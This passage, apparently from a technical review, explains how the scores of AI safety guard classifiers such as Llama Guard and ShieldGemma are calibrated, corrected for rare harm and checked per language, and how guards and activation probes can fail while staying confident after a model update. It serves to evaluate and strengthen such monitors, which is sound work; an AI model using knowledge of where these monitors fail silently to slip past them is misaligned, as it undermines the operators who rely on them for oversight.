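*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports much better results. It covers 18 guards from the Granite Guardian, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and GuardReasoner families on ten benchmarks. Before correction, ECE ranged from 6% to 28%, consistent with the averages of 9.5% to 25.8% that Lek and colleagues measured for guards from the first three families. After isotonic regression, Platt scaling or temperature scaling, ECE was below 2.5% in most cases.

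The researchers do not state in their abstract which data they used to fit the corrections. The size of the improvement suggests they used labelled examples from the same benchmarks they tested on. Other studies that fitted and tested on the same source, including Kotte's and Safety-Flag, also report large reductions. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, applied their XSTest temperatures to datasets they had not used for fitting. The routing study also used isotonic regression and Platt scaling, which can correct a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate harm.

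If this explanation is right, the two studies don't conflict. The routing study shows how well an operator can do with labels from its own traffic, and Liu and colleagues show what happens without them. In Shen's experiments, the best temperature for the same 7-billion-parameter model was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, so a correction for one kind of text can be badly wrong for another.

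Confidence thresholds for sending cases to review can also fail to transfer to new data. When Pham and colleagues reused a threshold on new benchmarks, their guard without calibration training sent most cases to review. They point out that such a guard can still have a high F1 on the cases it doesn't send to review, because those are the easy ones.

The routing study used the corrected scores in a cascade, where a small guard judges every text and passes the uncertain ones to a larger guard. A cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guard to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and cost 55% less to run than the larger guard alone. If cost is proportional to the number of parameters, the small guard costs a quarter as much per text, so a 55% saving means it passed on about 20% of texts.

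This saving does not in itself show that recalibration helped. Temperature scaling leaves the order of confidence unchanged, so any threshold on the scaled scores has an equivalent on the original scores that passes on exactly the same texts. Its advantage is that the operator can choose the threshold from an acceptable error rate. An offset, by contrast, moves the point of greatest uncertainty. In the example of a classifier that adds 2 to all log-odds, texts with a 50% chance of being harmful score 0.88. An uncorrected cascade would instead pass on texts that score near 0.5, of which only 12% are harmful.

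### Correcting for prevalence

A guard calibrated on balanced data overestimates harm in traffic where harm is rare, so its scores need correcting. Suppose the prevalence is π in the calibration data and π′ in live traffic. The corrected odds of harm are

$$\frac{f'}{1-f'} = \frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If half of the calibration data was harmful but only 1% of traffic is, the correction divides the odds by 99, which gives odds of 0.040, or a probability of 3.9%. The table shows other cases.

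| Score, calibrated on balanced data | 10% of traffic harmful | 1% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 31% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 68% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

At a prevalence of 1%, the correction subtracts 4.6 from the log-odds. An operator can instead leave the scores alone and move the threshold. The earlier threshold of 0.1, which applies when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, then becomes 0.92 on the original scores. For WildGuard, contextual calibration would do almost the reverse, adding 5.3 to the log-odds.

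Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, explain the assumption behind the formula with the example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it causes the same symptoms as before. For a guard model, the harmful texts in live traffic must resemble the harmful texts in the calibration data, and the harmless texts must resemble the harmless ones. Class weights require the same condition.

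The operator also needs to know π′. Alexandari and colleagues study a way to estimate it from unlabelled texts. The operator starts with the old prevalence as the estimate, corrects every score for that estimate, takes the average corrected score as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. For example, suppose that on balanced data a guard scores 90% of harmful texts 0.9 and the rest 0.1, while it scores 10% of harmless texts 0.9 and the rest 0.1. If 14% of live texts score 0.9, the first four estimates are 50%, 21%, 12% and 9%, and they settle at 5%, the true prevalence.

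This method requires good calibration, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that the classifier must also be reasonably accurate. On image data, Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling left a systematic gap between average scores and the true class proportions. Adding an offset for each class, which for two classes amounts to Platt scaling, improved the estimates.

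Even then, when harm is rare, small changes in the harmless texts can make the prevalence estimate badly wrong. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful, and the guard gives a score of 0.9 to 12% of harmless live texts rather than the 10% that the method assumes. The method attributes the extra high scores to harm and estimates a prevalence of 3.5%. Labelling a random sample of a few thousand texts is slower but doesn't depend on the guard.

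Developers can also train a guard on data with the natural proportion of unsafe texts. *TWGuard* compares a guard trained on Taiwanese data in which 7.2% of texts are unsafe with one trained on balanced data. The guard trained at the natural rate had higher precision, fewer false positives and slightly lower recall. Its AUPRC was also slightly higher, so a shift in the scores does not fully explain the difference.

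The opposite mismatch can make a guard useless for ordinary traffic. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish safety classifier on a benchmark where 97% of texts belong to the "crime" category. When they chose its thresholds using part of this benchmark, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. This failure is hard to detect from the benchmark score, because a classifier that always answers "crime" gets a micro F1 of 0.91. Thresholds fitted on a more balanced set were usable, but the classifier then missed more of the adversarial prompts.

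Górski and colleagues report that fitting a temperature for each category recovered the classifier's performance on this benchmark, while Platt scaling and isotonic regression did not. Since temperature scaling doesn't change how the texts are ranked or which ones score above 0.5, any gain in F1 presumably came from the new thresholds. The temperatures improved the Brier score but not ECE.

### When a low Smooth ECE hides bad decisions

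Rare harm also makes an average error hard to interpret. Suppose 1% of an operator's traffic scores 0.9, but only 30% of those texts are harmful. All other texts have low, perfectly calibrated scores. The high scores are 0.6 too high, and no errors of opposite sign cancel them, so smooth ECE is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006.

By most standards this is excellent calibration. But if the operator blocks every text scored above 0.5, the guard blocks 10,000 texts per million, and 7,000 of those are harmless. A classifier that scored every text 0.006 too high would have the same Smooth ECE, and its operator would hardly notice the error. The logit-scale version also gives 0.006, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

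An operator can find the problem by measuring calibration only among blocked texts. In a random sample of 200 blocked texts, about 60 would be harmful, compared with the 180 expected from their scores. This check selects texts by score, so it avoids the distortion from measuring calibration only on harmful texts.

A separate sample of texts near the threshold is useful because it shows whether the threshold is in the right place. Suppose the operator's weighing of missed harm against false alarms again puts the threshold at 0.1. Of 300 texts that score between 0.08 and 0.12, about 30 should be harmful if the guard is calibrated. If only 9 are, the guard overestimates harm there and the threshold should be higher. Calibration errors at 0.6 or 0.9 matter less to this operator, as long as the actual rate of harm at those scores is above 10%.

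Checking the texts that the guard lets through takes many more labels. Shen uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact binomial limit, to guarantee a maximum error rate among the answers a model gives without review. With 200 labelled questions per task, only 3 of 22 combinations of model and task met a maximum of 20%, and none met a maximum of 10%. If an operator labels 300 texts that a guard passed and finds none harmful, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm among passed texts is about 1%. When 1% of all traffic is harmful, that limit is no lower than the rate without a guard. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labelled texts, none of them harmful, and the guarantee holds only while the traffic stays the same.

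The overconfident-error rate, which counts confident mistakes, is useful only with the right denominator. The 7,000 wrongly blocked texts are 70% of all blocked texts, but with a cut-off of 80% confidence, they add only 0.7 percentage points to the rate if the operator divides by all traffic.

Operators also need separate results for each language or group of users. Suppose that half of the texts the guard scores 0.5 are in English and half are in Polish, and that 30% of the English texts and 70% of the Polish ones are harmful. Overall, 50% are harmful, so the guard is calibrated at that score, and these texts add nothing to Smooth ECE at any bandwidth. But the guard overestimates harm in English and underestimates it in Polish. Separate reliability diagrams would show this, and a separate offset for each language could correct it.

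Some groups are too small for a full calibration curve. The test data that Górski and colleagues used has only four vulgar texts, far too few to estimate the rate of harm at several scores. Pooling several months of labels, or fitting only an offset for the smallest groups, would give more stable results than fitting a full curve to each.

### Classifiers that fail while staying confident

Calibration can also break down when a developer updates the model whose internal representations a classifier uses. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulates this for toxicity classifiers. The researchers turned a balanced set of 10,000 online comments into embeddings, each a list of about 900 to 1,000 numbers taken from inside a language model. They trained a logistic regression on these embeddings to detect toxic comments, then altered the test embeddings by increasing amounts while keeping the classifier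 fixed.

AUROC was initially between 0.85 and 0.90. Disturbances below 0.01 lowered it by less than 5%, but at 0.028 it was 0.50, no better than guessing. At that point, accuracy was 51.7%, while average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73. The researchers report that 72% of the wrong verdicts had a confidence above 80%. At the largest disturbance, binned ECE had risen from 1.2% to 22.6%.

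Confidence stays high because logistic regression computes it from the magnitude of a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Random changes to the embedding often flip the sum's sign, which reverses the verdict, but they don't systematically reduce its magnitude. The scores no longer contain any information about toxicity, so recalibrating the classifier would remove its overconfidence only by moving every score close to 0.5. The developer has to retrain it on the new embeddings.

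The experiment probably exaggerates how fragile such classifiers are in practice. The researchers' formula for Gaussian drift implies that they added independent noise of size 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. That noise would have a total length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, and would rotate the embedding by about 30 degrees, rather than the one degree or so that the researchers state. They acknowledge that real updates may cause different kinds of change, and they didn't test the classifiers on embeddings from an actual update.

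The risk is still relevant to activation probes, which depend on a chatbot's internal representations staying the same. An operator who monitors only average confidence could miss a failure like this one, since a fall from 0.85 to 0.73 might mean that users are sending harder texts. Labelling a small sample after each update is a much better test. In a sample of 100 texts, accuracy would be about 21 percentage points below average confidence, roughly four times the standard error.
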